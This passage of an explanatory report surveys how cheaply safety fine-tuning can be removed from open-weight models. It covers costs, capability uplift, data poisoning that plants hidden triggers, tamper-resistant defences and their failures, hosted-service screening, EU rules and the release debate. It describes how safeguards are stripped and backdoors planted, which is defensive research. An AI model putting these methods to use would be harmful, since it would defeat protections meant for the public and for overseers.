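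Training on the hospital's refusals would take even less time. Three passes over 300 refusals of 200 tokens each come to 180,000 tokens, which take about 22 seconds to process. But if a pharmacist spends five minutes writing each refusal, writing all 300 takes 25 hours, and testing the trained model takes even longer.

Pretraining accounts for most of the cost of building a model. A common rule of thumb is to train on at least 20 tokens per weight, which is 160 billion tokens for this model. The same chip would need 222 days to process them. Anyone who downloads the finished model, including an attacker, gets the result of that work for free.

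Memory used to be the bigger obstacle. Full training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the software stores the weight, its gradient and several running totals. LoRA needs the gradients and totals only for its small add-on, and it also saves nearly a third of the computation. Quantisation stores each frozen weight in fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, which introduces small rounding errors. The table gives rough minimums that exclude the activations and the add-on.

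| Number of weights | Full training | LoRA, 16-bit weights | LoRA, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 128 GB | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 1,120 GB | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| 975 billion | 15,600 GB | 1,950 GB | 488 GB |

The last row is the size of Inkling, an open-weight model released in July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists at least 2 terabytes of memory for running the 16-bit version and 600 gigabytes for the quantised one. Inkling uses 41 billion of its weights for each token, so a million tokens of full training would take about ten minutes on the chip above, if the chip could hold the model. This training would take five times as much computation as training the 8-billion-weight model, but over 120 times as much memory.

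Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is even larger. Forkast reports that it has 2.8 trillion weights and that the download is about 1.56 terabytes, or roughly 4.5 bits per weight. No ordinary computer can hold a model that size, but anyone with enough money can rent a cluster that can.

Hosted training services remove the memory problem and much of the need for skill. The customer uploads examples and pays by the token, and the company supplies the chips and software. The company can inspect the examples and turn the customer away, but that check has not been dependable. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning removed the safeguards of closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google despite the companies' moderation systems. A company can still withdraw its service, which it can't do with weights that people have already downloaded.

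### The price of removing refusals

The first widely cited costs come from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (October 2023). Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that ordinary, harmless datasets weakened safeguards, though less severely, so some customers were probably weakening them by accident.

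That month, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported undoing the safety training of downloadable models for less than $200, using a single chip. The fine-tuned version of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its scores on two tests of general ability.

By July 2024, fine-tuning a model of the same size cost less than $2.50 and took 45 minutes, according to *Badllama 3* (2024). A model with 8 billion weights cost less than $0.50. The paper estimates that the computing time generally needed fell from hundreds of chip-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Lermen and colleagues' budget nine months earlier was $200, 80 times as much as $2.50, but the true fall in price is uncertain because that budget covered several models and both figures are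 upper limits.

The best cost estimate for a recent large model comes from *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*, which researchers from several institutions released in April 2026. They used less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work to reduce the model's refusals, according to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* Another summary, *Automated draft from LLL*, adds that refusals fell from 100% to 5% while the model kept its main abilities. Both accounts are second-hand, but the cost is believable. Thinking Machines lists sixteen large chips as one set-up for running Inkling in 16-bit form. At $3 per chip per hour, that many chips would cost $480 for ten hours.

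The cost of fine-tuning the best available open model hasn't fallen since 2023. But Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights, many more than Llama 2, so the cost per weight has fallen. Kimi K2.5 is also far more capable.

The number of examples needed has fallen too. Researchers reported in February 2026 that training on a single prompt could weaken the safeguards of many models. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) describes the same weakness in 16 open and closed models trained on harmless examples. So few examples could be enough if safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer.

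The need for expert skill was the last real barrier to removing refusals from open-weight models, and it has mostly gone. NPR reported in May 2026, in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, that automated tools could do in minutes what had once required a senior specialist. The site it examined listed over 6,000 models altered by one particular method to stop them refusing, compared with about 600 in 2024. Many users now only need to download a model that someone else has altered.

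The count is weak evidence of harm, because it doesn't show how many people use these models, and many of the copies may be small or nearly identical. NPR's evidence of misuse was anecdotal, such as someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to plan a bombing. NPR also mentions legitimate uses, including security research and police simulations of possible attacks. There is clearer evidence of what the modified models will do. CTC at West Point, a terrorism research centre at the US military academy, describes a pilot test of terrorist misuse that found almost no safeguards left in them.

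### Adding ability is harder

A model that no longer refuses requests can still provide only what it already knows. Giving it new dangerous abilities is a different task, and OpenAI has made the most thorough public attempt. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the company tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work.

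OpenAI's paper "Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" considers an attacker who has expert staff, specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Even the bottom of that range, $1 million, is 2,000 times the $500 spent on fine-tuning Kimi K2.5. The paper's experiments also used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which few attackers could match.

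Refusals were easy to remove. A further stage of training cut them to nearly 0% on unsafe prompts without lowering scores on general science questions.

Wallace and colleagues then trained the model on specialist biology material and on searching the web. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the retrained one beat the rough expert baseline of 20%. Someone who saw only those two scores would greatly overestimate how much biology the model had learned from the training. The model still fell short of experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had added extra training data for that task.

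The comparison models were a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse, and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. On four outside tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model that could search the web.

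The cybersecurity results were weaker. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions, but its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model failed completely unless it had hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there was no refusal to remove. Searching the web helped in only 4% of attempts. Most failures came from general problems, such as poor time management or giving up too soon. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning and several ways of using repeated attempts, but none added more than four points.

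OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but it didn't retrain the rival open models, which counts in the study's favour because it probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead over them. The study could still have missed some of the danger, because the training data was fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and nobody tried adding back the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

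### Does that conclusion hold for newer models?

The claim probably holds for gpt-oss, but it is weak evidence about open-weight models from 2026, particularly in cybersecurity. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into fully. CAISI (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps.

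The network had no active defenders, contained a deliberate way in, and wasn't one of those OpenAI had used. Still, gpt-oss had scored zero on OpenAI's simulated networks after specialised training, while Kimi K3 did this as released. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, so nobody had to pay to remove them.

Open-weight models have also narrowed their gap with closed models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025. The institute adds that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

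An attacker who wants a more capable model may do better to wait a few months for the next release than to spend a million dollars training the current one. Fine-tuning added almost nothing to gpt-oss in cybersecurity, whereas the average on the 32-step network rose from 11 steps with GLM-5.2 in June to 17 with Kimi K3 in July.

There is less public evidence on biology. Nexairi Mentis quotes the Kimi K2.5 evaluation as finding "similar dual-use capabilities to GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5", with significantly fewer refusals on dangerous requests. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, which is older than GPT-5.2, as "High" in biology. A retrained gpt-oss fell below that level, but we can't safely assume that a retrained Kimi K2.5 would too.

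Thinking Machines Lab ran its own worst-case fine-tuning study before releasing Inkling, and concluded in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. But the models it compared Inkling with were much stronger than those of a year before. If every developer measures only the added risk, a series of releases can each pass the test and still lead to a dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this and recommend judging absolute risk as well.

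### Poisoned documents

Someone without access to the weights or a training service can try to get harmful text into a developer's training data, and the developer pays for the computation. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per weight, and the rest on about 10 or 40. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach it to write gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

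Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, the share is

$$\frac{4.2\times10^{5}}{2.6\times10^{11}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

Earlier work had assumed a share of 0.1%, or about 155,000 documents at this model size. This overstated the number of documents an attacker needs by a factor of roughly 600.

A likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. The number of training steps that include a poisoned document also seems to matter. When Souly and colleagues put many poisoned documents in the same step, the model needed more of them in total to learn the harmful behaviour.

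Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase was present. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected how well the trigger worked, while the number of poisoned examples mattered far more. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama models refused normally, so they would have passed a standard safety test.

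A hospital that buys training examples from a contractor therefore can't assume that a tiny fraction of bad ones will be harmless. Dubiński and colleagues' mixing experiments also suggest this.

It is less clear how much this threatens finished chat models. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might need more documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar trigger that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a behaviour planted in pretraining survives the safety training that follows, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. The largest models of 2026 are about 200 times bigger than the largest in the study, though most use only part of their weights for each token.

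### Breaking and repairing the same model

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang and colleagues compared removing safeguards with restoring them, using six training methods on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Four of the methods, including LoRA, were forms of supervised fine-tuning that train few weights. The other two were the preference methods DPO and ORPO, the second of which adds an ordinary supervised term. They counted how many of 1,900 unsafe questions each model answered.

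ORPO was the most effective method for removing safeguards, and the only one that worked on Google's Gemma 2. It lowered the models' average score on four general tests from 74.7 to 73.6. Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA lowered the average to 68.5 but needed the fewest examples. Thirteen were enough to weaken the safeguards of every model except Gemma 2. After successful training, the models had similar weak spots, largely regardless of their original strengths, probably because they had all learned from the same data.

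DPO was poor at removing safeguards but the best at restoring them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because refusals are nearly all worded alike, so a method that trains the model to copy specific answers can replace them easily. Safe answers vary much more, they argue, and DPO is less likely to overfit to particular phrases because it only trains the model to prefer the safer of two answers. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiments don't test it separately.

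Restoring safety also had side effects. DPO noticeably lowered Llama 3.1's scores on the general tests, and it wasn't the best way to repair models that had been misaligned with LoRA. Most attempts to misalign Gemma 2 had failed, yet some of the repair methods then made it less safe. A developer who gives every downloaded model extra safety training as a precaution could therefore make a sound model worse.

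In a further test, Zhang and colleagues made Llama 3.1 unsafe and then repaired it, five times in a row. With each round, the attack left the model slightly less unsafe, the repair left it slightly less safe, and its general usefulness declined modestly.

The repair tests covered only two small models, and the study didn't include reinforcement learning. The data may matter as much as the method, since the larger and more varied of two safety datasets gave better repairs.

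*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) studied models that handle images and text and had become less safe after fine-tuning on data with some harmful examples. Training again without those examples restored only part of the lost safety. When the harmful examples were included, LoRA reduced safety more than full fine-tuning did, possibly because it learned more readily from a small number of them.

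### Who gains from cheap training?

Removing the safeguards from an 8-billion-weight model takes minutes of computing, and so does restoring them. But an attacker needs only one working copy, which others can then download. According to *Badllama 3*, the add-on that removes Llama 3's safeguards is smaller than 100 megabytes, and it works on anyone's copy. A defender can repair only the copies they run, and has to check that the repair covers every kind of harmful request and leaves the model useful. Quick fine-tuning therefore gives attackers the advantage over refusals in open-weight models.

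Defenders gain more from cheap testing. A developer can train away a model's refusals before release to see what it would do without them, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. A rough answer costs little, but a study as thorough as OpenAI's takes far more money and expertise. Independent researchers also benefit. They have done most of their work on emergent misalignment and its remedies with open-weight models, and UK AISI points out that some kinds of safety research need access to the weights.

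Defenders may benefit more from extra time than from cheap training. The most capable closed models appear several months before comparable open ones, and defenders can use them in that time to find and fix security holes. Thinking Machines proposes releasing strong models in stages, first through monitored access and hosted training for approved defenders, and publishing the weights only when the evidence supports it. It acknowledges that each group of defenders given access also adds people who could misuse the model. The stages also have to be short, because a gap of 4 to 7 months leaves a hospital or a small company little time to update its systems.

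## Can removing safeguards be made more expensive?

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't stop anyone from retraining them, but may be able to make the retraining slower and more expensive. Researchers usually measure a safeguard by the number of fine-tuning steps or examples it withstands before the behaviour it was meant to prevent comes back. The safeguard must also allow ordinary fine-tuning, so that a hospital, for example, can adapt the model to its needs. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) compare measuring a safeguard's durability to rating a safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not indefinitely.

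### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known early attempt is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, designed to rehearse attacks during training:

1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning that scrambles its activations for hazardous text.
2. Fine-tune a copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
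3. Measure how much hazardous knowledge the copy has recovered.
4. Adjust the original model so that an attacked copy would recover less, while keeping its behaviour on harmless text the same.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, in this case 750 times.

In symbols, the training looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{hazard}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

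where $a(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack $a$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the two goals. The first loss is low when the attacked copy is still uncertain about hazardous text. Tracing its gradient back through all 64 steps would be very expensive, so Tamirisa and colleagues take the gradient at the attacked copy and apply it directly to the original.

The tests used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Random guessing would get about 25% of them right. The results after retraining are averages over up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

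| Subject | Original model | TAR, before retraining | TAR, after retraining | General knowledge, original and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

The same attacks brought the biology score back to 64.9% in a model treated with the unlearning method RMU, so TAR looked like a large advance. However, TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by about ten points, and it did much less to preserve refusals. After retraining, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% without it.

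A defense's average result across attacks is a poor measure of its security, because an attacker can try several and keep the best result. If an attack works 30% of the time, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, changing only the random seed. The published scores fell within the range of their results, so the original team had reported its runs correctly. But for each attack, the most successful of the five runs raised the biology score above 60%, close to the level of the undefended model. RepNoise, another defence from 2024, also failed in some runs when the training examples were shuffled. Its original tests had always presented them in the same order.

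Small differences in software and settings also mattered, as did the wording around the test questions. The first released TAR model scored about 25% on biology questions in the standard format but over 45% in its usual chat format, so it still had much of the knowledge it seemed to have lost.

A second version fixed that problem but often wrote nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on school maths, compared with 74.4% for the original model, and complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests. The original tests mainly measured general knowledge, where its score fell much less.

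Qi and colleagues note that TAR's developers had at first claimed resistance to 5,000 steps. The revised paper by Tamirisa and colleagues claims hundreds.

### The 2026 benchmarks

Defences are hard to compare when each team tests its own differently. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, five of which had extra defences. They tried nine kinds of tampering, usually with 40 settings for each model, and scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly they complied. They counted only tampered models that had lost no more than a tenth of their score on a general test, since a badly damaged model may comply but be of little use.

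Every model scored at least 0.74 under the most effective attack. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored 0.86 to 0.90. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model got about 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with 45% for the model it was based on. The researchers then applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful.

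Press reports in August 2026, when the study appeared at a conference, went beyond the tests by presenting this as a finding about all existing open-weight models. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 small models and only briefly tried two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion weights, which were no harder to alter. They didn't test defences that keep knowledge out of a model. The broad claim is probably right for refusals, though, because researchers cheaply weakened the refusals of Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights.

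The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. After some tuning, a defence called Booster lowered the harm score of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, although a Llama model with the same defence still scored 0.41. Such methods might therefore protect a customer who fine-tunes a model on data with a few bad examples, even if they do little against someone determined to remove the safeguards.

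*TamperBench* reports the worst version of a model that an attacker can obtain, but not how much work the attacker had to do. A second benchmark, *TamperTest*, comes closer to measuring that work. It tests the model throughout its retraining and combines the results into one score, because two defences that both fail in the end can still differ in how long they last.

### Leaving the knowledge out

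The defences so far mostly suppress something the model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed text about hazardous biology from the pretraining data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data.

The filter first flagged every document that contained at least two words or phrases from a list of technical terms, about 8% of the total. A small classifier then checked the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data, using less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model. Even a version of the filter that skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document had no visible effect on the model's other abilities.

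The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology papers over 10,000 steps. The models resisted this far better than models with earlier defences. Most earlier defences fail within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, a defence that trains a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on the same articles didn't raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. This fits the relearning tests, since the filtered models had no suppressed knowledge to bring back.

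The test is less impressive when measured in money. It took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip per hour. The blog post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates $200. The models largely resisted this attack, so breaking them completely would presumably cost more, but nobody has shown how much more.

A filtered model can still use hazardous information in its prompt. On 1,000 questions about biology papers, the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the summary with each question. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document with a search tool could also read it without the model. That is less reassuring if the model can explain or combine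 documents that the person wouldn't understand.

They also tried adding documents with false information about hazardous biology. This didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess well on multiple-choice tests, and were too disconnected to instil coherent false beliefs.

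Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help with models that already exist. It probably suits biology better than cybersecurity, where much of the hazardous knowledge is ordinary knowledge of programming and networks that a coding assistant needs.

### Copying only what the model shows

Another way to get a model without the knowledge is to run unlearning on a finished model and then distill it, which means training a fresh model to imitate its outputs. If those outputs no longer contain the knowledge, the fresh model has little chance to learn it.

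*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tests this idea by trying to remove Korean from small models that had learned both English and Korean. The researchers trained one of these models to imitate a model that had only seen English. The two models' outputs became almost identical, but the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A model trained the same way from random weights learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's weights had kept knowledge of Korean that its outputs no longer showed.

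Starting from random weights is expensive, so the researchers looked for a compromise that damages the old weights without wiping them completely:

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model remains. The researchers then trained the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one. A larger $\alpha$ made Korean harder to relearn but required longer training to restore the English. At the strongest setting, the result was about as robust as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% as much compute. The method needed labels on only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

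The saving in computation may be smaller than the figure suggests, because it counts only training steps. At each step, the unlearned model also has to produce outputs for the model being trained to imitate. If the two models are the same size, this adds roughly a third to the computation, bringing the total to 80% to 107% of what retraining needs. The saving in labels is more dependable. Developers also often distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones anyway, so running unlearning first would add very little computation.

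The method was less convincing on a realistic task, removing knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity from a Gemma model with 2 billion weights. It slowed relearning but lowered general knowledge by nearly 5%, and other methods had a similar tradeoff. The distillation used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining, so a full-scale run might do better, but nobody has published one.

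### What a hosted service can do

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers keeps the weights, so it can intervene at several stages that it couldn't control if anyone could download the model. It can screen the customer's data, and during training it can mix in examples of safe behaviour or penalise changes to the safeguards. Afterwards, it can test the model on harmful requests and, if it fails, repair it or decline to release it to the customer. Hossain and colleagues classify defences by these stages and note that the later ones require central control of the fine-tuning.

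Screening can fail because harm doesn't always lie in any single example, as with the 90 facts about Hitler. Hossain and colleagues also cite several studies in which customers could get past the filters with harmless-looking data. Testing the finished model helps, but it can miss a hidden trigger.

Imperfect screening can still make removing safeguards harder. If it forces an attacker to hide a few harmful examples among many harmless ones, and the service also limits the length of training, the attack starts to resemble the weak one that Booster partly resisted. The service can also monitor how the model is used after training. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Anthropic automatically screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. Neither measure is possible for a model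 that runs on someone else's computer.

### The EU's one-third rule

Laws could also deter harmful changes by holding the people who make them responsible. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and someone who modifies such a model can become a provider too. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

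The guidelines presume that a modification is significant if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The rule doesn't apply to the company that built the model, whose own later fine-tuning counts as part of the same model.

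At $3 an hour for the chip used in the earlier cost estimates, reaching the lower fallback threshold would cost about $70,000 in computing, and reaching the higher one about $7 million. Researchers weakened Kimi K2.5's refusals for less than $500. The attack on the filtered biology models used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the pretraining total, and would need to be about 600 times longer to reach one third of that total. Even the attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, with $1 million to spend, could stay well below the higher threshold.

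The Commission probably never meant the rule to catch such changes. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission expected few current modifications to reach the threshold and intends to judge significant changes case by case. That leaves some room to treat a dangerous modification as significant even if it took little computing. A threshold low enough to catch the removal of refusals would also catch nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model, including the hospital, because the amount of computing a change takes is a very poor guide to what it does. A rule aimed at harmful changes would have to refer to the model's behaviour or distribution.

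The Commission's powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. The one-third figure comes from the 2025 guidelines, and the current text may differ, so anyone close to the threshold should check it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, became applicable on 27 July 2026. It also mentions guidelines on general-purpose AI dated 18 July 2026, which could be a newer version or a typo for 2025.

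### Should developers still release weights?

The case against releasing the weights of very capable models is that most of their safeguards are easy to remove and the release can't be undone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of open-weight models as irreversible and recommends judging them by the harm they could do after malicious fine-tuning. *Media Monitor* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it.

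Anthropic also sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The chip maker Nvidia has a commercial interest in the opposite view, which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promotes. But people benefit from being able to run open models privately, adapt them and study them, usually for less money. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that the NTIA, a US government agency, concluded in 2024 that the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions, but recommended building the capacity to monitor the risks and act on them.

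Open models also wouldn't disappear if one country restricted its own developers. Most of the capable ones are Chinese, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, because otherwise it would leave the field to China. The argument depends on whether those models would stay safer after fine-tuning. The evidence so far indicates that refusals can't survive it. Safeguards partly survive when a developer can filter a body of knowledge out of the pretraining data, which a well-resourced developer could afford to do.

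Even a durable safeguard mostly buys time. The blog post on tamper resistance works out how expensive a safeguard must be to break today if breaking it is to cost more than an attacker's budget $B$ for $T$ years:

$$C_{\text{today}} \ge B\,r^{T}$$

Here $r$ is the factor by which computing costs fall each year. To hold for three years against someone with $10,000, the safeguard would have to cost about $27,000 to break now if only chips improve, at 1.4 times a year. If training methods improve too, for a combined 4.2 times a year, it would have to cost about $740,000. The $27,000 figure is probably the better guide to retraining one particular model, whose size stays the same, while the $740,000 figure fits the cost of building a similar model from scratch. Even $27,000 is more than 100 times the estimated $200 cost of the attack on the filtered models. Breaking the safeguard may cost more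 for larger models, but the post found no published measurements of how resistance changes with size.

It is therefore sensible for a developer to decide whether to release a model as if it had no refusals, and to treat filtering as reducing the risk but not eliminating it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025) found no public sign that leading developers of open-weight models were thoroughly testing what their models could do without safeguards. OpenAI and Thinking Machines have since run such tests on gpt-oss and Inkling, though each company assessed its own model.
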